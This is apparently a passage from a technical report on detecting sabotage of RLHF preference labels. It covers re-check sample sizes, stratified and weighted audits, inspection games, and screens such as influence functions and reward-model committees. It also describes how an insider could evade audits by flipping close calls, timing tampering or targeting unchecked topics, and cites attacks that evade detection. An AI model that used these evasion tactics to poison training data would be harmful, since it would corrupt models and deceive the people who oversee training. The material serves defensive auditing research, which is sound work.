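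The model also covers sabotage. If an annotator flips a random share f of their labels, putting their agreement rate into this formula gives η = 1 − 2f. An annotator who flips 10% of their labels therefore has the same expected agreement rate as one who guesses on 20%, as in the first section's example of 50 flips and 100 guesses.

Liu and colleagues also calculated the lowest error any test could achieve, even one that knew what share of people would prefer each answer. The test had to distinguish an annotator who is careful on every comparison from one who is careful on 80% or 90%, and its error was the chance of a false alarm plus the chance of a miss. On three of four public datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, reducing this error to what they call a reasonable level took between 100 and 500 inspections per annotator. The fourth, Skywork, needed far fewer because most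 of its comparisons have a clear winner.

They conclude that the approach is infeasible. An annotator might produce 1,000 labels a week, and a company that could pay experts to check several hundred of them could hire the experts to do the labelling, though someone would then have to check the experts. A practical test needs more re-checks than their minimum. At 75% agreement, telling a fully careful annotator from one who guesses on a fifth of the comparisons takes about 860 re-checks, before any correction for testing 200 people.

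The range of 100 to 500 depends on estimates of how ambiguous the comparisons are. These estimates come from reward models for PKU-SafeRLHF and Skywork, and from GPT-4's scores for UltraFeedback. Only the HelpSteer estimate comes from human ratings, so the range is a rough guide to how human annotators would behave.

### Asking annotators to label the same comparison twice

As a cheaper alternative, Liu and colleagues propose self-consistency monitoring. The developer gives an annotator some comparisons a second time and counts how often the two labels match. Differences in taste between people no longer matter, because the annotator is compared only with themselves, and no expert is needed. If a careful annotator gives the same answer twice with probability s, the expected rate for someone who is careful on a share η of the comparisons is:

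1/2 + η × (s − 1/2)

In simulations, this method made fewer errors than the theoretical minimum for expert checks over a wide range of sample sizes, especially on PKU-SafeRLHF, where most comparisons are close. This is possible because the minimum applies only to tests without repeated labels. The paper uses assumed values of s rather than values measured on real annotators.

Other studies suggest that s varies widely. The experts studied by Zhao and colleagues gave the same judgement 94% of the time after at least two weeks. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer in only 68% of them. However, 75 comparisons is a small sample, and people could also rate the two answers as about the same, which makes a changed judgement more likely.

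With s at 94%, about 125 repeated comparisons are enough to tell a careful annotator from one who guesses a fifth of the time, compared with 860 expert re-checks. With s at 68%, it takes almost 1,900 repeated comparisons, so expert re-checks would be the better choice.

For sabotage, self-consistency has a more basic flaw. A saboteur who follows a rule, such as always preferring the answer that promotes a certain company, will give the same false label both times. Suppose that four annotators each repeat 100 comparisons and that s is 94%:

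| Annotator | Expected matches out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Careful and honest | 94 |
| Guesses on a fifth of the comparisons | 85 |
| Flips a random tenth each time, without remembering which | 78 |
| Flips a tenth according to a fixed rule | 94 |

A saboteur who follows a rule repeats their own earlier answers as often as an honest annotator does, so no number of repeated items will distinguish the two. A simple rule might make the saboteur more consistent, since it settles close calls that an honest person could decide either way. Liu and colleagues state that they do not assume bad intentions, and they model poor work as coin-flipping, which leaves this case out. They also analyse contracts that pay annotators for consistency, under which a saboteur who repeated every false answer would earn the full bonus.

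Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, describe an honest version of the same problem. An annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" can be highly consistent while measuring something the developer did not intend. They argue that consistency checks alone cannot reveal this, and recommend comparing how different groups of annotators respond to the same items or asking people how they interpret the criteria. These methods could also reveal a saboteur's rule, although a saboteur can lie when asked.

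Repeated comparisons are still useful after an annotator fails the agreement test. If the annotator rarely gives the same answer twice, carelessness is a good explanation. If they are very consistent but often disagree with the re-checkers, they have a stable reason for their choices, which could be unusual taste, a misunderstanding of the instructions or sabotage.

### Panels, clearer questions and written reasons

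The number of re-checks depends strongly on the honest agreement rate. Replacing the single re-checker with a panel of three and taking the majority's choice raises that rate. Suppose that on every comparison about 85% of people prefer one answer and 15% the other, which produces the 75% agreement rate of the worked example. An honest label then matches the panel's majority 81% of the time. Even a panel of thousands would raise this only to 85%, because the original annotator is still one person and sometimes holds the minority view.

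A panel of three reduces the number of comparisons needed to detect 1% flipped labels from 81,700 to about 42,700. But each comparison then needs three judgements, or about 128,000 in total, so for a large dataset, single re-checks of more labels take fewer judgements. Panels are more useful when labels are scarce. For example, if an annotator flips a fifth of their 500 labels, single re-checks could not reliably expose the annotator, but a panel could by examining a little over 300 of the labels.

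Specialists won't necessarily agree more than other people do. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (2026) cites work by Gordon and colleagues in which experts often failed to settle ordinary annotators' disagreements and added new ones that reflected their professional perspectives.

Clearer questions may help more than extra people. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) revised its instructions after several pilot rounds, and the rate at which annotators did not contradict each other on comparisons rose from 63% to 75%. A rise that size in the agreement rate would cut the number of re-checks by more than a factor of four. Agreement is higher still on narrow questions. In *MKA* (2026), which tests AI systems on professional tasks, human raters who judged whether an answer met a specific criterion agreed 99.8% of the time.

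The developer could replace part of the overall judgement with narrow questions, such as whether an answer contains a factual error or follows the requested format. The auditor could then treat re-checks of those labels as almost error-free. Choosing between two sound answers would still be a matter of taste. The developer has to introduce the questions before labelling starts, because giving a re-checker better instructions does not make the old labels less ambiguous.

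Written reasons give the auditor more to examine than the choice alone. Annotators for HelpSteer3 had to justify each choice in 10 to 50 words. If someone writes that an answer gives the wrong date and the date is correct, the auditor has found a false statement, which is better evidence of manipulation than a difference in taste. But a saboteur can usually claim that an answer seemed too long or too dry, which nobody can refute.

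Stated reasons also seem only loosely connected with agreement. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) asked annotators to pick a reason for each choice, such as that the answer was more accurate or more concise. The link between these reasons and agreement fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055). The study also tracked how annotators read, and those who went back and forth between the two answers at least twice disagreed with others more often. The paper interprets this switching as indecision. Such reading records might help show that an unexpected label came from honest doubt, at least until annotators learn that someone is looking at them.

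### Re-checking only clear-cut comparisons

The auditor can also raise the agreement rate by leaving out close comparisons. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) measured how often one HelpSteer3 annotator preferred the same answer as the others when the others were unanimous. The rate was 96% where the others' preference was weak and 100% where it was stronger. Outliers and the worst disagreements had already been removed from the data, so the rate on raw labels would be lower. Assuming 97% agreement on clear-cut comparisons is therefore plausible but optimistic.

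At that rate, detecting tampering with 1% of the clear-cut labels takes 4,080 re-checks, about a twentieth of the number needed at 75%. These re-checks work like gold questions (see "Testing annotators with hidden questions and shared items"), except that the auditor chooses the comparisons after the annotators have labelled them.

People other than the annotator under suspicion must decide which comparisons count as clear-cut, even if it would be convenient to sort the data by annotators' own ratings of "much better" or "slightly better". *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* left the "slightly better" choices out of its model tests because they were so inconsistent. If an auditor did the same, a saboteur could keep every flipped label out of the sample by marking it "slightly better".

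Even if comparisons are sorted honestly, an insider who learns of the policy can avoid detection by flipping only close calls, no matter how many clear-cut labels the audit covers. Re-checks have the least power on close comparisons. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), a study of grammar correction, had language models label pairs of corrected texts and compared the labels with the consensus of human annotators. They matched on 77.4% of the pairs where the models had been unanimous and on 57.9% of those where the models had split. At an agreement rate of 58%, detecting that 1% of labels had been flipped would take about a million re-checks.

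## Deciding which labels to sample

Suppose an insider flips 50 labels, all within one topic of 2,000 comparisons, such as politics. An auditor who samples uniformly from the whole dataset needs 5,815 checks for a 95% chance of including at least one of the 50, even if the re-checks never err. On average, only 116 of those checks fall on political questions. An auditor who samples the political questions separately needs 115 checks for the same chance. The 119 uniform checks that rule out general degradation have only a 6% chance of including any of the 50.

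The saving comes from knowing which topics to check. If the dataset consisted of 50 topics of this size and the developer wanted to protect them all equally, it would need 50 × 115 = 5,750 checks, almost as many as a uniform sample would need.

Honest disagreement increases the number of re-checks needed. At an agreement rate of 75%, re-checking all 2,000 political labels would reveal the 50 flips only about 36% of the time. If the auditor re-checked only clear-cut comparisons, where agreement is 97%, about 770 re-checks would be enough, provided flips were as common among those comparisons as in the rest of the topic. The calculations below assume a reliable re-check unless they include an agreement rate.

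### Ways to divide the dataset

Dividing the data into strata by topic helps catch an insider with a narrow aim, while other ways of dividing it help catch other kinds of insiders.

| Stratum | Insider it can expose | How the insider could escape |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator | An annotator who flips their own labels | Several annotators flip a few labels each |
| Vendor | Vendor staff, if the developer uses several vendors | Tampering takes place after delivery |
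| Delivery batch | Someone who edits the files of particular weeks | The edits cover all batches evenly |
| Date of last change | Someone who alters labels after the annotators have finished | False dates |
| Topic | Anyone with a narrow aim, at any stage | False topic tags, or a topic the developer did not list |
| Last person to edit the record | A reviewer or a member of the data team | Edits from a colleague's account, or outside the log |

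The last of these divisions can save the most work. Suppose a reviewer edited 400 labels, including the 50 political flips. An auditor who samples that reviewer's edits needs 22 checks for a 95% chance of finding a flip. This depends on a log that the reviewer cannot alter (see "Protecting the records and acting on a finding").

Sorting by annotator alone can blame the wrong person. If someone on the data team flips labels in one annotator's work, that annotator's agreement rate falls. The auditor should check who last edited the mismatched labels before drawing conclusions about the annotator.

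One re-check counts towards every stratum that contains the label. If the auditor re-checks 25 labels from each of the 200 annotators, about 100 of those 5,000 labels will be on politics, so the auditor needs only about 15 more on that topic. But each additional way of dividing the labels adds tests, and honest disagreement can cause a false alarm in any of them, so the Bonferroni correction from the previous section has to cover them all.

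### A valid statement about the whole dataset

When strata have different sampling rates, estimating the number of flips in the dataset requires weighting each flip found by the number of labels it represents. Suppose the auditor checks 115 of the 2,000 political labels and finds three flips, then checks 500 of the other 98,000 labels and finds one. Each political label in the sample represents 2,000/115, or about 17.4 labels, and each of the others represents 98,000/500, or 196. The correct estimate is 3 × 17.4 + 1 × 196, or about 248 flips, which is 0.25% of the dataset. Applying the raw share of flips in the sample (4 of 615, or 0.65%) to the whole dataset would give about 650.

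If neither sample contains a flip, the upper limit on flips in the whole dataset depends on the lowest sampling rate, because flips are most likely to go unnoticed where the auditor checks least. Here the lowest rate is 500/98,000, or 0.51%. By the rule of three, the limit at 95% confidence is about 3/0.0051, or 590 flips, wherever they are. If the auditor had checked only political labels, a clean sample would set no limit on flips elsewhere.

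Shekhar, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement*, give a general method for company accounts. An auditor wants to know what fraction of the total money in a set of transactions is misstated. Each checked transaction contributes:

misstated share of the transaction × (its share of the total value / its chance of selection)

Dividing by the chance of selection keeps heavily sampled transactions from dominating the result. As with the method Lin and colleagues tested on wildlife records, predictions can guide the selection and the auditor can stop at any point.

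To make an estimate from the sample, the auditor must know every label's chance of selection. Labels that someone picks by hand because they look odd have no known chance, so the auditor should investigate them but keep them out of the estimate.

### Weighting by impact on training

Financial auditors often use monetary unit sampling, which makes a transaction's chance of selection proportional to its value. *Conservative statistical post-election audits* (2008) suggests that election audits could use a similar method, but warns that giving ballots unequal chances of selection might raise legal objections, which would not apply to labels.

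For labels, the natural counterpart of monetary value is the flip-impact score from *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, which measures how far a flip could shift training. Using it to choose re-checks is an inference from that work, since the paper uses the scores to delete comparisons or reduce their weight. *Checking election outcome accuracy* (2009) gives the number of draws for weighted sampling:

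draws = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − M/E)

Sampling labels in proportion to their impact scores removes the advantage an insider would gain by flipping a few high-impact labels. Suppose the 100,000 labels in the worked example have an average score of 0.6, for a combined score of 60,000. If an insider flips the 2,500 highest-impact labels, with an average score of 1.5, the flipped labels have a combined score of 3,750, and 47 draws give a 95% chance of finding at least one. With labels that score only 0.3, the insider would need 12,500 flips for the same total impact, and 47 draws would again be enough. A uniform sample would need 119 draws to detect the attack with 2,500 flips at the same confidence.

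The gain could be much smaller against a real attack. In the paper's targeted attack, 42% of the highest-impact labels were false, compared with 30% of labels in a uniform sample. Sampling strictly by impact would also never select the comparisons with a score of zero.

Each protected topic still needs a separate sample, even with weighting. With β set to 1, no score can exceed 2, so the 50 political flips have a combined score of at most 100 out of a total of 60,000. Finding one of them would take about 1,800 weighted draws, compared with 115 checks within the topic.

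### An insider who knows the plan

An insider who learns that the auditor is concentrating on politics can tamper with labels on another topic. Inspection games are mathematical models of this kind of problem, in which an inspector with limited resources faces someone who may want to break the rules and plans how to do so (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020, *Inspection Games over Time*).

*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) uses ticket checks in Munich as a simple example. A passenger either pays the fare or risks the fine. The best rate of checks is the fare divided by the fine, because at that rate both choices cost the passenger the same on average. With a fare of €3 and a fine of €60, inspectors should check 5% of passengers, regardless of what the inspectors are paid. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) calls it a key finding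 about such games that each side's best random mix of choices depends entirely on the other side's payoffs. An auditor therefore has to estimate what an insider would gain in each stratum.

Suppose an insider will flip 50 labels in either politics or health, each with 2,000 comparisons, and the auditor can afford 115 checks in total. Success is worth 2 to the insider in politics and 1 in health, and getting caught is worth 0. If the auditor puts every check into one topic, the insider's average gain is:

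| Auditor checks | Insider flips politics | Insider flips health |
|---|---|---|
| Only politics | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Only health | 2.00 | 0.05 |

The 0.10 is the value of 2 multiplied by the 5% chance that 115 checks miss every flip. If the auditor's choice of topic is predictable, the insider can gain at least 1. The auditor can do better by choosing at random, checking politics with probability x and health otherwise. The insider's average gain is then 0.10x + 2(1 − x) in politics and x + 0.05(1 − x) in health. Both equal 0.70 when x is 68%, so knowing the probability doesn't help the insider choose a topic. If x were higher, the insider would do better in health, and if it were lower, in politics.

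The auditor can do better still by dividing the checks between the two topics. With 71 checks in politics and 44 in health, the insider's gain is about 0.32 in either topic. An even division would leave a gain of 0.46 in politics. Dividing the checks works because the earliest checks in a topic reduce the insider's chance of escape the most. In health, the first 44 cut that chance from 100% to 32%, and another 71 would cut it only to 5%. The auditor now randomizes only which labels to check within each topic. An insider may know that the auditor will check 71 political labels, but not which ones.

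Avenhaus and Kilgour (2004), in *Efficient distributions of arms‐control inspection effort*, analysed how an inspector should allocate effort between two parties. If each extra unit of effort adds less to the chance of detection than the last, the inspector should divide the effort in fixed proportions. If each extra unit adds more than the last, the inspector should pick one party at random and put all the effort there.

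Honest disagreement can put a label audit in the latter situation. Suppose the auditor has 5,000 re-checks, the agreement rate is 75%, and one of the 200 annotators flips 100 of their 500 labels. With 25 re-checks per annotator and the strict threshold from the previous section, the saboteur has about a 1% chance of failing the test. If the auditor instead picks ten annotators at random and re-checks all their labels, the chance of catching the saboteur is nearly 5%. However, this second plan also has only a 5% chance of catching someone who flips every label, while 25 re-checks per annotator would catch that person 97% of the time. A developer with the budget should give every annotator a small test and fully re-check a few annotators chosen at random.

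Fear of punishment can deter an insider from tampering at all. In Avenhaus's model of arms control, a violator gains d by escaping detection and loses b if caught, and obeys the rules if the chance of escape is below 1/(1 + d/b). In the health topic, where that chance is 32%, an insider would stay honest if b were more than about half of d. But finding a flipped label does not reveal who flipped it. If many people could have altered the record, an insider may reasonably expect to keep their job even if the audit finds the tampering.

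The same reasoning covers more than two strata. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, study false claims for benefits and loans. They set the chance of auditing each kind of claim at:

(payment − u) / penalty

Here u is the average gain that the plan leaves to a false claimant. If two claims pay 100 and 200 and the penalty is 400 for either, audit rates of 12.5% and 37.5% reduce the average gain from each to 50. With tiny adjustments, such plans come as close as desired to the best possible result. The model Das and Yu developed with Zhang also covers fixed audit budgets.

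*Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) reaches a similar result for a hospital that audits employees' access to patient records. In its model, the employee learns the audit probabilities before choosing which records to misuse. The paper argues that an audit plan, like a cryptographic algorithm, should remain secure even when everyone knows it. *Get Your Workload in Order* (2018) makes the same assumption about would-be violators, and has the auditor randomize the order in which it works through different types of alert.

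The audit plans of Das et al. and Blocki et al. may both assign no audits to options that offer the violator too little. This is efficient if the auditor has judged the violator's aims correctly, but a developer that misjudged them would leave an insider's real target unchecked.

### Audits while labelling continues

When a vendor delivers in batches and its staff notice each audit, an insider can also choose when to tamper. Game theorists have studied this problem since the 1960s, when Melvin Dresher modelled inspections under arms-control agreements. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) restates and extends Dresher's game.

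Suppose an auditor can examine two of six weekly deliveries and will detect any tampering in those two. The insider tampers at most once, gaining 1 by escaping and losing 1 if caught. If the auditor picks the two weeks at random in advance, the insider can wait for the second audit and then tamper without risk. The insider gains nothing only if the second audit falls in the last week, so the average gain is 0.67.

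The best plan holds audits back. With n weeks and m audits left, the chance of auditing the current week should be:

S(n − 1, m − 1) / S(n, m)

S(n, m) is the number of ways to choose at most m weeks out of n. With six weeks and two audits, S(6, 2) is 1 + 6 + 15 = 22 and S(5, 1) is 6, so the auditor should examine the first delivery with a probability of 6/22, or 27%. As long as the auditor has not used an audit, the probability rises to 31% in the second week, 36% in the third and 43% in the fourth, and the auditor examines both of the last two deliveries. This reduces the insider's average gain to 0.45.

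Announcing the plan can help the auditor. Von Stengel shows that if the insider believes the auditor will stick to these probabilities, the insider will act honestly as long as any audits remain. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) call this leadership in *Inspection games*. If the developer can wait, it is simpler to sample from all six batches after the last delivery.

### Drawing the sample

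The auditor should freeze the labels before drawing the sample. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, warned that a violator may tamper with the population to make detection less likely. An insider who can still edit the data after the draw could restore the honest labels in the sample and leave the other flipped labels in place. The freeze must also cover the topic tags and annotator names that define the strata, or an insider could move flipped labels into a stratum with a lower sampling rate.

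A computer selects the sample using a seed, a starting number that determines the whole selection, and no insider should be able to choose that number. If an audit has a 95% chance of detecting the tampering, about one seed in twenty produces a sample with no flipped labels, and an insider who can try seeds in private will find one after about twenty attempts. One safeguard is to use the result of a named public lottery, held after the freeze, as the seed.

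If the seed is public, an insider with a copy of the dataset could work out which labels the auditor will check and try to influence the re-checkers. The auditor can prevent this by combining the lottery result with a secret number that was sealed before the lottery. Nobody can then choose the seed, and only people who know the secret number can reconstruct the sample. The auditor should also fix the strata and sampling rates before the draw.

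No one who might influence the result should know which labels the auditor is re-checking. Fines covered only about half the cost of Munich's ticket inspectors, and Avenhaus suggests this was partly because habitual fare dodgers recognized the inspectors before they could check any tickets. Re-checks sent to a vendor as a separate batch would be just as easy to recognize. The developer can mix them with new comparisons, and should hide the original label and the reason for selection from the re-checkers.

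Some of the budget should always go to a uniform sample, which can catch threats that nobody listed. *Conservative statistical post-election audits* describes a base rate of sampling as a broad check for gross errors. In the worked example, 1,000 uniform checks give every label at least a 1% chance of selection. If these and all the targeted checks find no flips, we can be 95% confident that the dataset contains at most about 300. If someone plants a hidden trigger with 100 flips, the uniform checks have a 63% chance of including at least one of them, even if the flips are scattered across every topic and annotator.

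## Using models to pick out suspicious labels

An auditor can have a model score all 100,000 labels and ask people to re-check the most suspicious ones, instead of drawing labels at random. Suppose an insider has flipped 500 labels, and the model flags 80% of the flipped labels and 5% of the honest ones. It would flag 400 flipped labels and 4,975 honest ones, so only 7.4% of the flagged labels would be flipped, but that is about fifteen times the share in the whole dataset. If re-checks are always correct, an auditor would need to check 39 flagged labels to have a 95% chance of finding a flipped one, compared with 598 labels drawn from the whole dataset.

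The 5% figure is optimistic. When researchers tested real screens on human feedback, even the best one had to flag at least a third of the honest labels to catch 80% of the flipped labels.

### High training loss

The easiest screen is to train a reward model on the dataset and rank the labels by their training loss (the penalty for poor predictions), highest first. This puts the labels that the model rates least probable at the top.

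Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, tested this on 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. They flipped 6.56% of the labels to favour longer answers in one test and 4.17% to favour flattering answers in another, and trained a reward model on the altered data in each case. Catching 80% of the flipped labels with the ranking meant also flagging 64% of the honest labels in the length test and 70% in the flattery test, compared with 80% if labels were chosen at random.

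The 1,000 product recommendations in the worked example show why loss is a weak signal. Honest annotators chose the neutral answer 800 times. Suppose the reward model learns only to tell neutral answers from promotional ones, and gives each kind a probability equal to its share of the labels.

| Flips | Labels for neutral | Labels for promotional | Penalty, neutral | Penalty, promotional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
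| 0 | 800 | 200 | 0.22 | 1.61 |
| 50 | 750 | 250 | 0.29 | 1.39 |
| 300 | 500 | 500 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 400 | 400 | 600 | 0.92 | 0.51 |

If the insider flips 50 labels, they get the same penalty as the 200 honest labels for promotional answers, so the screen flags all 250 or none. Re-checks can't separate the two groups either, because a re-checker would prefer the neutral answer 80% of the time in both. If the insider flips 400 labels, the model learns the insider's preference, and the honest labels for neutral answers get the higher penalty.

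Some newer methods estimate the reliability of each label during training. *RE-PO* (2025) gives an example from a public dataset in which the prompt asked for only a single number. The chosen answer gave the right number, followed by a long run of irrelevant and partly wrong text, and the method assigned that label a confidence of about 0.037. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates the probability that each label is flipped, and its estimates closely matched simulated flips. Both methods learn from the labels under audit, so an insider who flips enough labels of one kind could probably mislead them.

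### Models that never saw the labels

A model trained on other data cannot have learned the insider's preference from these labels. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, measured how much this matters for image labels. They used an attack that plants a hidden trigger by changing 1,500 of the 50,000 labels in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. One of their checks counted how many of the 20 images most similar to a given image had a different label.

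In the attack meant to get dogs classified as cats, the check's performance depended on which model measured similarity. With the model trained on the tampered labels, the check ranked a random flipped label as more suspicious than a random unflipped one 54.6% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. With a public image model that had not been trained on the labels, it did so 96.7% of the time. The original type of model reached 99.5% when trained on clean labels, so the poor result came from the tampered labels, not the type of model.

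The number of false alarms differed just as much. Ranking by loss flagged 29,393 honest labels (61%) in order to catch 90% of the flips. A check that used the public model to compare each image with the average for its class flagged only 2,082 (4%) to catch the same share. The gain would probably be smaller on preference data, because honest raters disagree more about preferences than about whether a photograph shows a dog, which makes a flipped label harder to tell from an honest one.

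For preference data, the outside model can be a reward model trained elsewhere. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) used one to check the order of the answers in public DPO datasets. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 cleaning methods. One used a committee of six public reward models and flagged a comparison if most of them preferred the rejected answer. Yeh and Li then trained Llama 3 8B on the cleaned data and used a separate reward model to score its answers. Higher scores are better, and scores are comparable only within a column.

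| Cleaning method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Committee, remove flagged | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Committee, reverse flagged labels | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Highest loss, remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| GPT-4o, remove flagged | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |

Removing what the committee flagged gave the best average score on every dataset. Reversing the flagged labels was much riskier and halved the score on PKU-SafeRLHF. But these results do not show that the committee can find sabotage. Nobody had planted false labels, and Yeh and Li acknowledge that their benchmark cannot measure how many bad labels a method finds or how many good ones it flags. They read 50 of the flagged comparisons from HelpSteer2 and found that many had a poor prompt, such as a bare greeting or a vague question.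 A method that ignored the labels and kept the 6,000 most complex prompts also beat the uncleaned data on three of the four datasets.

### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how a model would change if one label counted slightly more in training. Min and colleagues used it to find labels that make a reward model worse on a small set of trusted comparisons:

influence = −(gradient of the trusted penalty) × (1 / curvature) × (gradient of the label's penalty)

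The label's gradient describes how its own penalty would change if each of the model's weights rose slightly. The curvature of the total training penalty determines how far the weights would move if that label counted for more. Multiplying this movement by the gradient of the trusted penalty gives the change in the model's performance on the trusted comparisons. A label with positive influence is suspicious because counting it for more would make that performance worse.

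A toy reward model illustrates this with a single weight, for length in hundreds of words. Half of its training labels favour an answer that is 200 words longer and half favour one that is 200 words shorter, so the weight stays at zero after training. A label for the longer answer then has a gradient of −1, and the average curvature is 1. If the auditor trusts one comparison, in which the better answer is 100 words shorter, its gradient is 0.5. The influence of a label for the longer answer is −0.5 × 1 × (−1) = 0.5, and that of a label for the shorter answer is −0.5. All labels for the longer answer have the same influence, whether an annotator honestly preferred it or an insider flipped the label.

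In a large model, each gradient is a long list of numbers (42 million in this study), and the curvature is a matrix so large that it has to be approximated. Min and colleagues compressed each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. For 100,000 labels, compression took 11.1 hours and computing the influence scores took another 92 seconds.

Influence functions clearly beat loss in the tests, but they still flagged many honest labels. The table shows what the measured rates would mean for a dataset of 100,000 labels, 500 of them flipped.

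| Screen that catches 80% of flips | Honest labels flagged | Total flagged | Flips among those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic example | 5% | 5,375 | 7.4% |
| Influence, length test | 34% | 33,800 | 1.2% |
| Influence, flattery test | 51% | 51,200 | 0.8% |
| Loss, length test | 64% | 64,000 | 0.6% |
| Loss, flattery test | 70% | 70,300 | 0.6% |
| Random choice | 80% | 80,000 | 0.5% |

The trusted comparisons have to match the insider's aim. In the length test, the better answer in each trusted comparison was also the shorter one. About 50 comparisons were enough, but they had to resemble the data under audit. When they came from HelpSteer2, the chance of ranking a flipped label above an honest one fell from 80% to 62%. An auditor could prepare a trusted set for each protected topic, but would probably miss an aim that nobody had thought of.

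Min and colleagues also ran the length screen on the original HH-RLHF labels, without planting any flips. Reviewers judged 47 of the 100 most suspicious labels wrong and 38 right, and called 15 ties. Of 100 random labels, they judged 13 wrong and 69 right. Leaving out ties, they agreed with 45% of the flagged labels and 84% of the random ones. An auditor who expected the usual 75% agreement among flagged labels would suspect sabotage in a dataset where none is known. For a fair baseline, the auditor should run the same screen on similar data known to be honest.

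*PRISM* (2026) applies influence functions to examples that a model learns to imitate, such as insecure code and faulty mathematics, and does not look for flipped preference labels. Its filtering led to the lowest rate of dishonest answers among the methods compared for most of the amounts of data kept.

### Features inside the reward model

In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) searched reward models' internal activity for signs of unsafe preferences. They trained the models on about 102,000 safety comparisons and used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They looked for features whose activity differed greatly between chosen and rejected answers, and had GPT-4o rate how relevant each was to safety. They kept 32 of the 16,384 features, including ones for insults and for refusals to help with crime.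 They gave a comparison a low score if the chosen answer had less "safe" and more "unsafe" activity than the rejected one.

Removing the lowest-scoring 4% of comparisons raised accuracy on a safety benchmark from 92.3% to 94.2% for a one-billion-parameter model and from 94.9% to 96.5% for a three-billion-parameter model. Removing a random 4% gave 93.0% and 94.3%, respectively. The study did not test whether the scores could find labels that had been flipped as a test, so it gives no catch rate or false-alarm rate.

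One of its examples shows that an honest label can score badly. A user asked how to "poison the atmosphere" in a story, and the chosen answer gave writing advice while the rejected one refused to help with poisoning. The label is surely right, but it scored −1.39. The features also come from a reward model trained on the labels under audit, so tampering with the labels could distort the features.

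### Language models as re-checkers

A language model can re-label every comparison cheaply, without training on the dataset. Min and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro three worked examples and asked them which answer was more helpful. At the same false-alarm rate, influence functions had a catch rate 5.3% higher than GPT-4o's in the length test and 14.8% higher in the flattery test. Their catch rate was 25.6% and 11.9% higher than Gemini's in the same two tests.

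Using a single model to remove suspicious labels also worked poorly. In the benchmark by Yeh and Li, removing the labels that GPT-4o rejected made HelpSteer2 worse than leaving it uncleaned. GPT-4o had to pick a winner even when both answers were harmful, so it kept about half of those comparisons by chance, whereas the committee's votes tended to split. Shi and colleagues found that removing the 4% of comparisons that GPT-4o-mini ranked lowest gave a score of 92.6% on the safety benchmark, slightly less than removing a random 4%.

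All these tests used models from 2024, and current models are much better at spotting factual errors. But greater ability does not resolve disagreements about taste. A model that agrees with honest labels 75% of the time would detect no more tampering than a human re-checker with the same agreement rate. Whoever chooses the model and writes its instructions also becomes an insider, because a biased instruction would affect every re-check.

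### Flips chosen to do damage

*Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tests defences against an attacker who flips labels to promote or demote a particular outcome, such as one answer to a prompt. Three of the defences remove suspicious data. One looks for statistical outliers, another uses Meta-Sift, a newer method for separating out tampered data, and the third removes the labels with the highest loss and retrains the model. A fourth defence, ALIBI, adds random noise to the labels and then corrects for it statistically.

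| Setting | Labels flipped | Effect of the defences |
|---|---|---|
| Safety of LLaMA 7B's answers | 0.3% | None significant; the attack still succeeded nearly every time |
| Simulated robots | Up to 10% | ALIBI helped in two of three tasks; outlier and loss removal mostly did not |
| Atari games | Up to 10% | ALIBI and loss removal helped somewhat; outlier removal generally did not |
| Amazon product ratings | 10% | ALIBI cut success from 100% to about 60% for promotion and 40% for demotion |

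Wu and colleagues left Meta-Sift out of the language-model test because it was impractical at that scale. The loss defence failed in that test even though it was given the number of false labels, which no auditor has, and removed one and a half times that many. The researchers measured only whether the attack still worked, so their results do not show how many flipped labels each defence found.

Many of the answers in the paper's language-model data were nearly identical, and the attack flipped the comparisons most similar to its target. Because the flipped comparisons resemble one another, a model can learn them as a consistent preference. The paper argues that even manual screening cannot reliably identify such labels, because they may just reflect unusual tastes.

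Later work has not solved the problem. Dey and Islam tested an attacker who knows the check. The check that worked best on ordinary flipped labels compares each image with class averages, but it found only 1.4% of the flips chosen to evade it. A cruder check, which compares each image with 20 neighbours, found 58.5% of the same flips. The attacker could place only five flips that evaded the neighbour check, compared with 579 that evaded the class-average check.

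They also found that a better detection score did not guarantee a safer model. In the dog-to-cat attack, a widely used method called Confident Learning ranked flipped labels above honest ones slightly more often than the check based on class averages did. But after each method removed the same number of images, the attack still worked 67% of the time with Confident Learning and 26% of the time with class averages. The results can differ in this way because the detection score measures the whole ranking, but the auditor acts only on the top of it.

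### Using a screen with a random sample

A clean result from a screen does not by itself show how likely the screen was to catch tampering. Suppose the auditor re-checks all 5,375 flagged labels perfectly and finds no flips. If the screen caught 80% of an insider's flips, this would almost rule out tampering with even a few labels. But the 80% comes from planted test flips, and a real insider's flips may differ from them. The insider's flips may also share a feature that lets them escape the screen, so it could miss them all.

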